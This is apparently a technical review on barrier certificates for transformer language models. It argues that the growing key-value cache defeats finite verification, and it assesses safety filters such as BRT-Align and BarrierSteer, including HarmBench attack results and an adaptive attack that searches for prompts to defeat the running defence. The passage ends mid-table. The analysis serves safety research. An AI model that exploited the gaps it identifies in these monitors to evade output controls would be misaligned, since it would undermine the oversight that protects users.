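# Barrier certificates for language models whose key-value cache grows with every token

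## What does a barrier certificate prove, and what does a transformer carry from one token to the next?

A barrier certificate is a mathematical function that proves a system can never reach a state its designers regard as unsafe. The function must be zero or negative wherever the system may start and positive wherever the system would be unsafe, and no single step of the system may raise it from zero or below to above zero. A system that meets these conditions stays where the function is zero or negative, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how machines such as aircraft, robots and power grids change over time and how to steer them. It lets engineers prove a machine safe without simulating its possible histories.

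A language model's state also changes over time. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. A barrier certificate for such a model would be useful because it would cover every continuation of a conversation, however long. But engineers normally state these certificates for systems whose state is a fixed-length list of numbers, and a transformer stores information about earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which gains an entry with every token.

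### The barrier argument

The state of a system is whatever one must know now, besides future inputs, to determine how the system can continue. For a thrown ball that means position and velocity; position alone would leave the next moment open. Write the state as x, and let the system move in steps:

x' = f(x, w)

Here x' is the next state and w is a disturbance, something that affects the step and that nobody controls. The engineer knows only that w lies in some set W. Let X be the set of all states. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a real number to each state in X and meets three conditions:

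- Start condition: B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- Unsafe condition: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- Step condition: if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, w)) ≤ 0 for every w in W.

The proof of safety is by induction. At step 0 the system is in a starting state, so B ≤ 0. If B ≤ 0 at step k, the step condition gives B ≤ 0 at step k + 1, whatever the disturbance. So B ≤ 0 at every step, and since every unsafe state has B > 0, the system never reaches one. The set of states with B ≤ 0 is called an invariant set because the system cannot leave it once inside. Checking a single step from every state in this set is enough to prove that the system stays there for any number of steps.

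For example, suppose a system's state is a single number x that updates by x' = 0.5x + w, where |w| ≤ 0.4. The system is safe while |x| ≤ 1 and can start anywhere in that range. B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier certificate for this system. It meets the start and unsafe conditions because it is at most 0 when |x| ≤ 1 and positive otherwise. It also meets the step condition, because |x| ≤ 1 implies |x'| ≤ 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so B(x') ≤ −0.1, which is below the limit of 0.

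The safe set contains the states that satisfy the safety constraint now, but the system may be able to leave it on the next step. In the same example, if the limit on the disturbance rises to 0.6, the safe set is still |x| ≤ 1, but a push of 0.6 takes the system from x = 1 to 1.1. No smaller nonempty set inside it is invariant either, because a constant push of 0.6 drives x towards 1.2 from any starting point. Even with the original limit, the interval |x| ≤ 0.5 is safe but not invariant, since x = 0.5 can move to 0.65. The smallest symmetric interval that the system cannot leave under that limit is |x| ≤ 0.8.

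Barrier certificates in this form go back to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with sudden jumps, as a heated room does when its thermostat clicks on. For the continuous part, Prajna and Jadbabaie required that B not increase at any point where B = 0; for the jumps, they used the step condition above. Most earlier methods computed the reachable set, every state the system can get to, which is usually intractable for nonlinear systems. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, compared barrier certificates with Lyapunov functions, which prove stability without solving the equations of motion, and gave a version for random disturbances that bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and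 colleagues, 2019) traces the underlying idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo found necessary and sufficient conditions for a set to be invariant, which later researchers rediscovered more than once.

Definitions of the step condition vary in strength. *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) requires B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state, so B never rises. The function |x| − 1 fails this stricter test because a push of 0.4 from x = 0 raises B from −1 to −0.6, but max(|x|, 0.8) − 1 passes. Engineers accept the extra strictness because optimisation software can directly search the set of functions that meet a condition of this kind. Prajna and Jadbabaie showed that this set is convex, while the weaker condition gives a non-convex one.

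Murali and colleagues also prove a converse, that every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate. Their construction sets B to 0 on the reachable states and to 1 everywhere else. It has little practical use, because writing the function down requires the reachable set, which the method was meant to avoid computing. The hard part is finding a function simple enough to check.

### When something can steer

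A barrier certificate judges a system that runs by itself. A control barrier function applies to a system with an input u that a controller chooses, and it helps with the choosing. By convention the sign flips, so that a function h is zero or positive inside the set to be kept. In discrete time the condition is that for every x with h(x) ≥ 0 there is at least one allowed input u with

h(f(x, u)) ≥ h(x) − γ(h(x)),

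where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0 and γ(r) ≤ r. The right-hand side is never negative, so h stays at or above zero. It may fall, but the permitted fall shrinks to nothing as h approaches zero. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, add disturbances: for each state, one input must work against every w, because the controller commits itself before it learns which w has come.

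An earlier definition, which Ames and colleagues describe as stronger than necessary, required an input that keeps h from falling at all. Wang, Han and Egerstedt (2018), in *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares*, compared the corresponding conditions on a two-dimensional system without inputs. The relaxed condition, which allows h to fall, certified a much larger region.

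A control barrier function is mainly used as a filter. Another controller proposes an input, and the filter replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies the condition. Suppose x' = 1.5x + u + w, again with |w| ≤ 0.4 and |x| ≤ 1, and suppose the controller always proposes u = 0. Without the filter, x can keep growing, and x = 1 can become 1.9 in one step. With h(x) = 1 − |x| and the loosest choice, γ(r) = r, the filter changes nothing while |x| ≤ 0.4, because even the worst disturbance then leads no further than 1. At x = 1 the condition requires 1.5 + u + 0.4 ≤ 1, so the filter sets u = −0.9. The filter checks only one step ahead. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) starts from the resulting weakness that the smallest correction now may force larger ones later.

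In all these works, the numerical part of the state is a point in Rⁿ (a list of n real numbers), and n stays fixed while the system runs.

### Keys, values and the cache

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, makes it easy to see what a transformer keeps from one token to the next because it is small. It has 12 layers, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of at most 1,024 tokens.

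When a token arrives, the model looks up a list of 768 numbers for it and adds a second list that encodes its position. The sum is the token's first hidden vector. A hidden vector is the activation vector of one token at one layer, and it always has 768 entries. Each of the 12 layers then does the following.

1. It normalises the hidden vector and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value, each of 768 numbers. It divides these among 12 attention heads, 64 numbers to a head.
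2. In each head it takes the dot product of the new token's query with the key of every token so far, the new one included, and divides by √64 = 8. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one.
3. It uses the weights to average the tokens' values. The 12 averages, laid end to end, make up 768 numbers again.
4. It multiplies this attention output by another learned matrix, adds the product to the hidden vector, passes the sum through a small feed-forward network and adds that result as well. The new hidden vector goes up to the next layer.

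After layer 12, the model converts the last hidden vector into 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model then samples a token and repeats the process with that token as input.

To process the next token, each layer reuses the keys and values of all earlier tokens, but not their queries. The software therefore stores the keys and values from every layer, and this store is called the key-value cache.

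Keys and values can be cached only if later tokens cannot change them. Pakniyat (2026) proves that they cannot in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, published in October. Appending a token to a text leaves the older tokens' initial vectors unchanged, because the lookup treats each token separately. Inside a layer, a causal mask sets the score between an older token and any newer one to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero, so the older tokens' attention outputs do not change. Everything else in the layer acts on one token at a time, so the older tokens' hidden vectors leave the layer with the same values as before the new token was added, and the next layer receives the same inputs. By induction, this holds for all 12 layers. Since keys and values are computed from hidden vectors, the old cache entries never change.

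The other half of Pakniyat's proposition concerns the new token. At each layer its hidden vector depends only on its own vector from the layer below and on the cached keys and values. Hence there are two fixed functions, φ and η, such that

next cache = φ(cache, new token), and next logits = η(cache, new token).

At each step, the transformer uses nothing about the past except the cache. The cache is therefore an exact state in the control theory sense, with the incoming token as input. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes generation the same way, with the cache as the state, the sampled token as the action and a deterministic transition between caches. In the notation of the barrier argument, the cache is x and the sampled token is w, or u if a filter influences which token comes next.

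### What grows and what does not

Each token adds one key and one value, each containing 768 numbers, at each of 12 layers, for a total of 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers. The cache holds 184,320 numbers after ten tokens and about 18.9 million at the full context of 1,024 tokens. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a recurrent network whose state is a matrix with one row per token, whereas older recurrent networks carry a single vector from step to step. As the paper notes, one can unroll the matrix into a single long vector, but the length of that vector still depends on the number of tokens.

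The attention output is different from the cache, though descriptions of transformers sometimes confuse the two. Krishnamurthy says the cache's memory use grows linearly with the text, but then describes the cache as compressing the history into a "fixed-length representation for the current query". That phrase fits the attention output, which has 768 numbers per layer however long the text is, but not the cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) uses h for the cache, which covers every token so far, and o for the current token's final hidden vector, which has fixed length and is used to predict the next token.

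A small example shows why the fixed-length attention output cannot replace the growing cache. It uses a single head with two-dimensional keys and values, and ignores the scaling and the new token's own entry. One cache holds the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the values (4, 0) and (0, 4). Another holds the same keys, but both values are (2, 2). The query (1, 1) weights the two tokens equally and returns (2, 2) from either cache. The query (5, 0) puts more than 99 per cent of the weight on the first token, returning roughly (3.97, 0.03) from the first cache and (2, 2) from the second. Two caches can therefore give the same output at one token and different outputs at the next, so the output is not a state.

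An exact state can be smaller than the cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) stores one hidden vector per token and recomputes keys and values when the model needs them. On Google's Gemma 3-4B, this takes 5 kilobytes per token, compared with 136 for the cache. The text itself is smaller still, and with fixed weights it determines the whole cache. All of these grow with the length of the text, so the growth comes from a design in which any later token can attend to any earlier one, rather than from caching.

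Pakniyat's equality holds in exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on school mathematics problems, once with a cache and once recomputing the whole text at every token. In 16-bit arithmetic the two runs produced different text every time, even under greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. With rounding, a sum depends on the order of its terms, and the two procedures add in different orders. In 32-bit arithmetic the changed tokens disappeared. When Chodavarapu and Xu copied hidden vectors from one run into the other, they typically recovered less than 1 per cent of the difference, and they concluded that the difference lies in the cache. Rounding is probably a small matter for a certificate, which could treat it as one more bounded disturbance. But it is a reason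 to treat the cache, rather than the text, as the state of a deployed model, because the same text can leave slightly different numbers in the cache when the additions are done in another order, and this can eventually lead to different words.

### Three clocks

A step in the barrier argument could be a pass through one layer of the language model or the generation of one token. Pakniyat complains that control-theoretic accounts routinely confuse the two.

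Depth time counts layers. In GPT-2 small, it runs from 1 to 12 and restarts for the next token. During a pass, the number of tokens is fixed and each hidden vector has 768 entries. Proving that hidden vectors stay inside a region from layer 1 to layer 12 constrains that pass, but by itself implies nothing about the next token's vectors.

Token time counts generated tokens and has no natural end. The cache grows by 18,432 numbers with each token. But GPT-2 small has a limit of 1,024 tokens, beyond which something must be removed. Pakniyat deletes the oldest tokens, which turns generation into a Markov chain on a finite set of texts.

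Turn time counts the turns of a dialogue, each consisting of a user's message and the model's reply. Pakniyat uses a similar index that counts switches between generating text and running an external tool, such as a database query. In both cases, one step spans an unpredictable number of tokens and adds text that the model did not write. A turn with a 50-token question and a 200-token answer adds about 4.6 million numbers to GPT-2 small's cache.

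## Which step of the barrier argument fails when the cache grows?

When the cache grows, the step that fails is verification, in which engineers confirm with a finite calculation that the barrier certificate meets its conditions. The proof that a certificate meeting those conditions keeps the system safe is a short induction, which still works when the state grows.

The barrier argument relies on four premises:

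- One state space: a single set X contains every state the system can be in.
- One function: B assigns a number to every state in X.
- An update from X to itself: each step from a state in X leads to another state in X, so the step condition applies again.
- A finite check: someone can confirm the start, unsafe and step conditions in finite time.

Control theorists usually include the state space, the function and the update in their definitions. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, define a system by a state set X of fixed dimension and an update that maps X, together with some noise, back into X. They point out that this assumes the system cannot leave X. GPT-2 small's cache does not fit the definition, because every token adds numbers to it. A function defined only on ten-token caches has no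 value on an eleven-token cache, so the step condition cannot be written down.

### Repairing the state space, the function and the update

Let Xₙ be the set of caches that hold n tokens, and let X be the union of X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. Pakniyat does the same with texts, collecting strings of every finite length into one set. A state space need not consist of points with the same number of coordinates. Adding a token turns a cache in Xₙ into a cache in Xₙ₊₁, and both belong to X, so the update φ now maps X to itself. (Dimension is a weak guide here in any case, since a single real number can encode a whole history.)

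A function on this union consists of one function Bₙ for each length n. The start and unsafe conditions apply to each Bₙ as before. The step condition links each length to the next by requiring that if Bₙ(x) ≤ 0, then Bₙ₊₁(φ(x, w)) ≤ 0 for every token w the model might add.

If a conversation starts with a 50-token prompt, the start condition gives B₅₀ ≤ 0, the step condition gives B₅₁ ≤ 0, and so on for as long as the model keeps writing. The caches with Bₙ ≤ 0, taken over all n, form an invariant set, and this claim is well-posed. The converse that Murali and colleagues proved also holds here, because their construction depends only on which states the system can reach. If a model never reaches an unsafe cache at any length, a certificate for it exists, though nobody may be able to write it down.

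Control engineers already use families of barrier functions for other reasons. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) gives each time step its own function so that the certificate can follow moving obstacles. The systems it studies are random, so the certificate bounds a probability. The functions are at least 1 on unsafe states and at most α on starting states, and at step i the expected value may rise by at most a small allowance βᵢ. The system then stays safe with probability at least 1 − (α + the sum of the βᵢ). For an unstable two-dimensional system over 20 steps, the paper proves a safety probability of at least 0.89 using a family of degree-6 polynomials, compared with 0.19 using a single polynomial of degree 24.

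These families are finite, however. Mazouz and colleagues stop at a fixed horizon, at most 20 steps in their benchmarks. Oumer and colleagues cover unlimited time with a finite list of functions, but only because the last function is used for every later step. It must therefore satisfy the ordinary step condition with itself as its own successor. A growing cache rules this out because adding a token to a cache of n tokens never gives another cache of n tokens. No Bₙ can be its own successor, so the list has no last member.

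### What a finite check needs

Even for a system of fixed dimension, the step condition covers infinitely many states, so engineers need a finite calculation that proves it for all of them. They can write B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use a solver to find coefficients that turn each condition into a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. They can also evaluate the condition at a finite number of points and use a Lipschitz constant to bound how much it can change between them. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L × r.

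The earlier example x' = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.4 and B(x) = |x| − 1, shows how this works. The largest value B can take after one step is 0.5|x| − 0.6, which is −0.6 at x = 0. This bound changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and every point of the safe interval is within 1 of 0, so the bound is at most −0.1 on the whole interval. One evaluation is enough to check infinitely many states because the domain is bounded and the Lipschitz constant is known.

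With a growing cache, there is a separate step condition for every length. No finite set of sample points can cover every length, even if every number in every cache lies between −1 and 1, because a finite set contains caches of only finitely many lengths. In mathematical terms, the union of all the Xₙ is not compact. Each length also gives the solver a new set of variables. The Lipschitz constant may rise with n too, in which case sample points that are close enough together at 1,000 tokens may be too far apart at 100,000.

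### A toy cache

Infinitely many conditions are sometimes easy to check. For example, a cache could be a list of real numbers in which each new entry is 0.8 times the mean of the existing entries, plus noise between −0.1 and 0.1. Attention computes this mean when it weights all tokens equally.

Suppose that a cache is safe if every entry is at most 0.5, and let Bₙ be the largest entry minus 0.5. If no entry exceeds 0.5, neither does the mean, so the new entry is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. The set of caches with Bₙ ≤ 0 is therefore invariant, and it is non-trivial because it is not empty and contains no unsafe cache. The argument doesn't depend on the length n, so the same calculation proves the step condition for every n.

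Suppose instead that a cache is safe if its entries sum to at most 10. Twenty entries of 0.5 sum to 10, and the next entry can be 0.5 again, which makes 10.5, so the set of safe caches is not invariant. No nonempty subset of it is invariant either. If the noise is always 0.1, the mean approaches 0.5 from any starting cache, so the sum eventually grows by about 0.5 with each entry and passes 10.

If the first entry is at most 0.5, every cache of up to 20 entries has a sum of at most 10. The first violation can therefore occur no earlier than the 21st entry, so testing shorter caches would not have revealed it.

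A threshold that depends on length gives an invariant set here. If the sum is at most n/2 at one length, it is at most n/2 at every later length, because this condition is equivalent to the mean being at most 0.5. But if the real safety limit on the sum is 10, this set includes unsafe caches from the 21st entry onwards. A length-indexed family can therefore satisfy the step condition at every length and still fail the unsafe condition.

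The argument about the largest entry also works when the weights are unequal, as they are in real attention, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest number being averaged. A transformer layer then multiplies the average by a matrix, adds the result to the hidden vector and applies a feed-forward network. Any of these operations can push a number past the bound, so this argument alone is not enough to certify real caches of every length.

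### How attention's Lipschitz constant depends on length

Whether sample points can cover a real cache depends partly on attention's Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest case of their proof, each token is a single number. A token equal to 0 scores 0 with every key, so it weights all the tokens equally and its output is their mean. Moving that token slightly away from 0 shifts weight towards larger or smaller tokens, which changes the output at a rate proportional to the variance of the tokens, and that variance has no upper limit.

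Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that has a finite Lipschitz constant at each sequence length. It scores tokens by the distance between query and key instead of their dot product, and it uses the same matrix to compute queries and keys. Their bound on the constant still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as log N when changes are measured by the coordinate that moves most and as √N log N when they are measured by Euclidean distance.

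In most transformers the inputs to attention are not arbitrarily large, because the model normalises each hidden vector first. This keeps every vector within some radius R that depends only on the model's weights. For such inputs, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that one head of causally masked attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

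Here V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For fixed weights, the bound grows as √n.

The worst case is about that bad. For attention without the mask, and with V set to the identity, Castin and colleagues showed that the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for every n up to 1 + exp(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. They estimated γR² at between 100 and 1,000 for trained GPT-2 and BERT models. Even at 100, the result holds for sequences of up to about 10⁸⁶ tokens.

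Strictly speaking, a common Lipschitz constant for all lengths does exist. Castin and colleagues give a second bound that does not contain n:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²).

But ‖A‖ is at least γ, so with the same estimates this bound exceeds 10⁸⁶ times ‖V‖. A check using it would need sample points impossibly close together.

The constant grows more slowly on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues ran passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles through BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, and found that the constant grew roughly as the fourth root of n. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, the growth rate rose to √n. In the trained GPT-2 the constant sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also produced larger vectors after normalisation. If the fourth-root trend continued from 100 tokens to a million, the constant would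 rise tenfold, compared with a hundredfold under √n growth. A certificate has to use the worst case because it must hold for every cache in its set, including those an attacker constructs.

Newer bounds still depend on sequence length. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that takes the attention weights into account. It can grow linearly with the number of tokens, which is formally worse than √n, but it shrinks when attention concentrates on a single token, and it was tighter on the image models tested in the paper. To benefit from it, a certificate would have to guarantee that attention stays concentrated. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (a 2026 overview) still describes the bound as growing with both sequence length and input size.

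Part of the growth comes from the choice of distance. Suppose n tokens put nearly all their attention weight on one earlier token. If the value matrix preserves lengths, moving that token by δ moves each of the n outputs by about δ. The Euclidean distance between the old and new outputs, taken together, is then about δ√n. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) instead measures a change by the largest movement of any single token, which here is about δ. With this measure, attention has a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on context length, provided that inputs have size at most 1 and the scores are scaled slightly differently. The toy cache's invariant set also used a maximum over entries, while the set that failed used a sum.

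That result covers one attention operation, but a language model stacks many layers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure to train whole transformers under a Lipschitz limit. A 145-million-parameter model with a limit of 10 reached 21.2 per cent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, because the bound combines worst cases layer by layer and the observed activations were small. But a proof can use only a proven bound, and with this one and a safety margin of 0.1, each sample point would cover a radius of 10⁻²⁶⁵. So depth can make the bound useless even when the measure removes the dependence on length.

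### Padding the cache to its maximum size

Every deployed model has a maximum context, so its cache can take only finitely many lengths. One could therefore allocate room for the maximum number of tokens from the start, fill the empty places with zeros, and add a counter that records how many places are in use. The mask needs the counter to exclude the empty places, because a key of zeros gets a score of 0, which softmax turns into a positive weight.

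As mathematics, this reply is correct. The padded cache has a fixed number of coordinates. Its entries are bounded, because the model computes keys and values from normalised vectors. There are finitely many step conditions and one Lipschitz constant, so all four premises hold until the context is full. (What happens after that depends on how the system discards old tokens.)

The problem is the size of the padded cache, which for GPT-2 small always has the 18.9 million coordinates of a full context, plus the counter. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives a general formula for cache size, 2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × numbers per head × tokens. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this gives 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 = 258,048 numbers per token, or about 33.8 billion at 131,072 tokens.

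Some newer models store less per token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) has a context of 256,000 tokens, and the model-specification website ApX lists 61 layers and a compressed key-value vector of 512 numbers. If the cache holds only one such vector per layer for each token, it has about 8.0 billion coordinates when full. Singh finds that design choices change the storage per token by up to a factor of 12 across the models he compares, but that the cache still grows linearly with the text. Contexts are also getting longer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a report on DeepSeek-V4 whose title refers to a million-token context. At that length, even one number per token would give the cache a million coordinates.

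Recent work on finding certificates automatically deals with far smaller systems. In the first of Oumer and colleagues' two main case studies, a two-dimensional predator-prey model, their solver took 13.8 seconds to find a pair of polynomials that proved a safety probability of 0.856. In the second, a four-dimensional system, one variant of their method took 207 seconds and another took 1,739. Mazouz and colleagues test systems with one to four dimensions, plus obstacles. Their method took 721 seconds to certify ten steps of a four-dimensional car model, and a rival method ran out of time at 1,000 seconds.

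Size matters so much because the number of unknowns grows with it. According to Oumer and colleagues, a sum-of-squares search over m coordinates with polynomials of degree 2d has on the order of C(m + d, d)² unknowns, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For quadratic polynomials, the simplest useful choice, this is (m + 1)².

| State | Coordinates | Unknowns for a quadratic certificate |
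|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey model (Oumer and colleagues) | 2 | 9 |
| Car model (Mazouz and colleagues) | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-2 small, one token | 18,432 | 340 million |
| GPT-2 small, full context | 18.9 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mistral Large 3, full context | 8.0 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Llama-3.1-405B, 131,072 tokens | 33.8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

Storing one 4-byte number for each unknown in the fourth row would take about 1.4 million gigabytes. The third row is already far beyond the published case studies, so this kind of search would fail on GPT-2 small even if its cache never grew past one token. The search would also need a different model, because both groups assume the update is a polynomial, and softmax is not one.

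Mazouz and colleagues tried something close to padding. They added the coordinates of moving obstacles to the system's own, which gave the problem a fixed state space. Without obstacles, a single certificate for a two-dimensional oscillator over ten steps took about 7 seconds to compute. With one obstacle, which added two coordinates, it took 900 seconds at the same polynomial degree, and the safety probability it could prove stayed at 0.22. They preferred to keep the smaller state and use a family of functions.

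Padding also leaves a very large number of steps to certify. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, a probabilistic certificate needs an average risk allowance per token below about 0.00001 over GPT-2 small's 1,024 tokens, and below about 0.00000004 over Mistral Large 3's 256,000. A certificate for 1,024 tokens also does not cover a version of the model that accepts 2,048.

It may still be possible to certify a large state. The argument about the largest entry of the toy cache is as short for eight billion entries as for two, because it uses a property of averages rather than a search over polynomials. Growth only breaks the usual method of finding and checking certificates, which is to fix the variables, choose a template and leave the rest to a solver. A certificate for a growing cache therefore needs either a single argument that covers every length or a smaller state that still contains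 what safety depends on.

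## What do published barrier methods for language models use as the state?

Published methods that apply control theory to the safety of language models mostly avoid the growing cache by choosing a smaller state. Two use a single hidden vector, two use a sequence with a fixed number of tokens, and one uses a window of recent history. Filters that score the whole text, and a neural barrier function for dialogues, treat the history differently. Some of these methods work well in tests, but none comes with a proof that a language model stays safe as its cache grows. Their theorems, where they have any, concern systems simpler than the transformer.

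### Predicting harm from one hidden vector

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, begin with the exact state. They describe text generation as a system whose state is the key-value cache, but reject this description as impractical for safety analysis because the cache grows with every token. Their method, BRT-Align, instead uses the latest token's hidden vector at layer 20. Call this vector z. The method runs in token time. Karnik and Bansal also assume greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling, and write the motion as

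next z = f(z).

Karnik and Bansal treat z as a full state in this equation, although they call it a partially observable abstraction. A transformer computes the next layer-20 vector from the new token and the cache, and they do not show that z alone determines that vector.

BRT stands for backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system will enter a failure set within a given time. The estimate of this set uses a score ℓ that is positive for inoffensive text and zero or negative for offensive text. The value V(z) is the lowest score the response will reach between now and its end. A response that will later contain an insult therefore has V ≤ 0 while its words are still harmless.

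If V were computed exactly, the states with V > 0 would form an invariant set until the response ends. V is the smaller of the current score and the next token's V, so if V is positive now, it is also positive at the next token. But BRT-Align uses a neural network trained to approximate V, and Karnik and Bansal give no bound on its error and no invariance theorem.

The score also depends on more than z, because it comes from a classifier for offensive language that takes the whole text so far as input. Suppose two texts have nearly the same layer-20 vector at the latest token, and only one contains an insult 200 tokens back. Their scores may differ a great deal, but a network that receives only z will tend to give them similar values.

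The network works well as a warning system. Karnik and Bansal trained it on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful content, and responses from five open models. On Llama2-7b, it flagged 98.5 per cent of the responses that turned out offensive and passed 75.0 per cent of the inoffensive ones. They also tested SaP, an earlier method by Chen, As and Krause that draws linear boundaries around safe hidden vectors. SaP flagged every offensive response but also more than 99 per cent of the inoffensive ones. BRT-Align first flagged a response between the 7th and 12th token on average, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal report that this was, on average, 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text.

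False alarms matter here because most responses are harmless. About 14 per cent of Llama2-7b's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. At that rate, roughly three in five of the network's flags would be false alarms.

BRT-Align can also steer the model. When V falls to a set threshold, it tries random changes to z and applies the one that gives the highest V. Among prompts that had previously led to offensive responses, this made 84.8 per cent of Qwen2-1.5B's responses inoffensive, compared with 11.7 per cent for SaP. On the other four models, BRT-Align's figure ranged from 54.0 to 73.1 per cent. The gain over all prompts was smaller because most responses were already inoffensive. The share of inoffensive responses rose from 92.0 to 96.8 per cent on Qwen2-1.5B and from 98.1 to 98.3 per cent on gpt-oss-20b.

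The same classifier supplied the training scores and evaluated the results, so some of the gain may come from offensive text that the classifier misses. The changes to z can also be large. For Qwen2-1.5B, Karnik and Bansal allowed changes of length up to 100, while the longest layer-20 vector they measured had length 80. Some steered responses are incoherent, including one that asks how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal acknowledge this problem on some models. They also note that they tested only for offensive language and that the method still needs tests against attackers who adapt to it.

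### A control barrier function on the same vector

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also uses the latest token's hidden vector at layer 20 as the state and works in token time. Its method, BarrierSteer, treats a learned safety classifier as a control barrier function.

To train the classifier, they ran four models on harmful prompts, used another model to label each response safe or unsafe, and gave that label to the hidden vector of every token in the response. This produced about 2.75 million labelled vectors per model. They trained four small networks on these vectors and merged the networks into one smooth function h, which is zero or positive only where all four networks classify the vector as safe.

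When a network rejects the current vector zₜ, BarrierSteer takes the change since the previous token, zₜ − zₜ₋₁, and replaces it with the nearest change u that satisfies

∇h(zₜ) · u ≥ −α h(zₜ).

Here ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and α sets the steering strength. The corrected vector is zₜ₋₁ + u.

In one dimension, let h(z) = z, so that negative numbers are unsafe, and let α = 0.1. If z moves from 1 to −1, the condition requires u ≥ 0.1, so the filter replaces the change of −2 with +0.1, giving a corrected value of 1.1. If z moves from −1.5 to −1, the change of +0.5 already satisfies the condition, so the filter leaves z at −1, which is still unsafe. The filter therefore cancels movement towards the unsafe side, even when α is tiny, but, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, one correction does not always bring an unsafe vector back into the safe set.

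### Why the theorem implies little about the cache

Tran and colleagues prove their theorem for the system

dz/dt = u,

in which the change in the hidden vector equals the control. For this system, the filter's condition allows a positive h to shrink only exponentially, so it never reaches zero, and it pushes a negative h back towards zero. The proof does not need much from h. A controller that can push the state in any direction can satisfy the condition for any smooth function, except at unsafe points where its slope is zero. Neither the transformer's weights nor its cache appears in the system, so the theorem would be equally true if the vectors came from some other source.

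In a real transformer, an edit at layer 20 changes the logits and the current token's keys and values in higher layers, but it doesn't change any cache entries in lower layers. Before any new correction, the next token's layer-20 vector depends on that token and on those lower-layer entries, so the edit can affect this vector only by changing which token the model picks.

BRT-Align models steering as next z = f(z + u). Under that equation, if an edit replaced z with the layer-20 vector from a different, harmless conversation, generation would continue as if the harmless conversation had taken place. In the transformer, however, the lower layers of the cache would still hold the harmful conversation, and the next layer-20 vector would be computed from that conversation plus one new token.

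Meeting the condition at one token therefore doesn't guarantee that the next token will meet it, so BarrierSteer has to check every token. A stronger filter could make the learned set invariant by overwriting every layer-20 vector that falls outside it. But the output would still depend on the whole sequence of vectors, including those of the prompt, and the set constrains each vector separately. Tran and colleagues call their dynamics a local, one-step approximation. They say that BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee, and that later layers can produce unsafe text from a vector the classifier accepts.

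### How well BarrierSteer works

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, using 80 kinds of harmful behaviour held out of training. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The static attacks come from nine methods that also supplied training data. The adaptive attack, which they used only for testing, searches for prompts that defeat the model while the defence is running.

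| Model | Static, no defence | Static, SaP | Static, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, SaP | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
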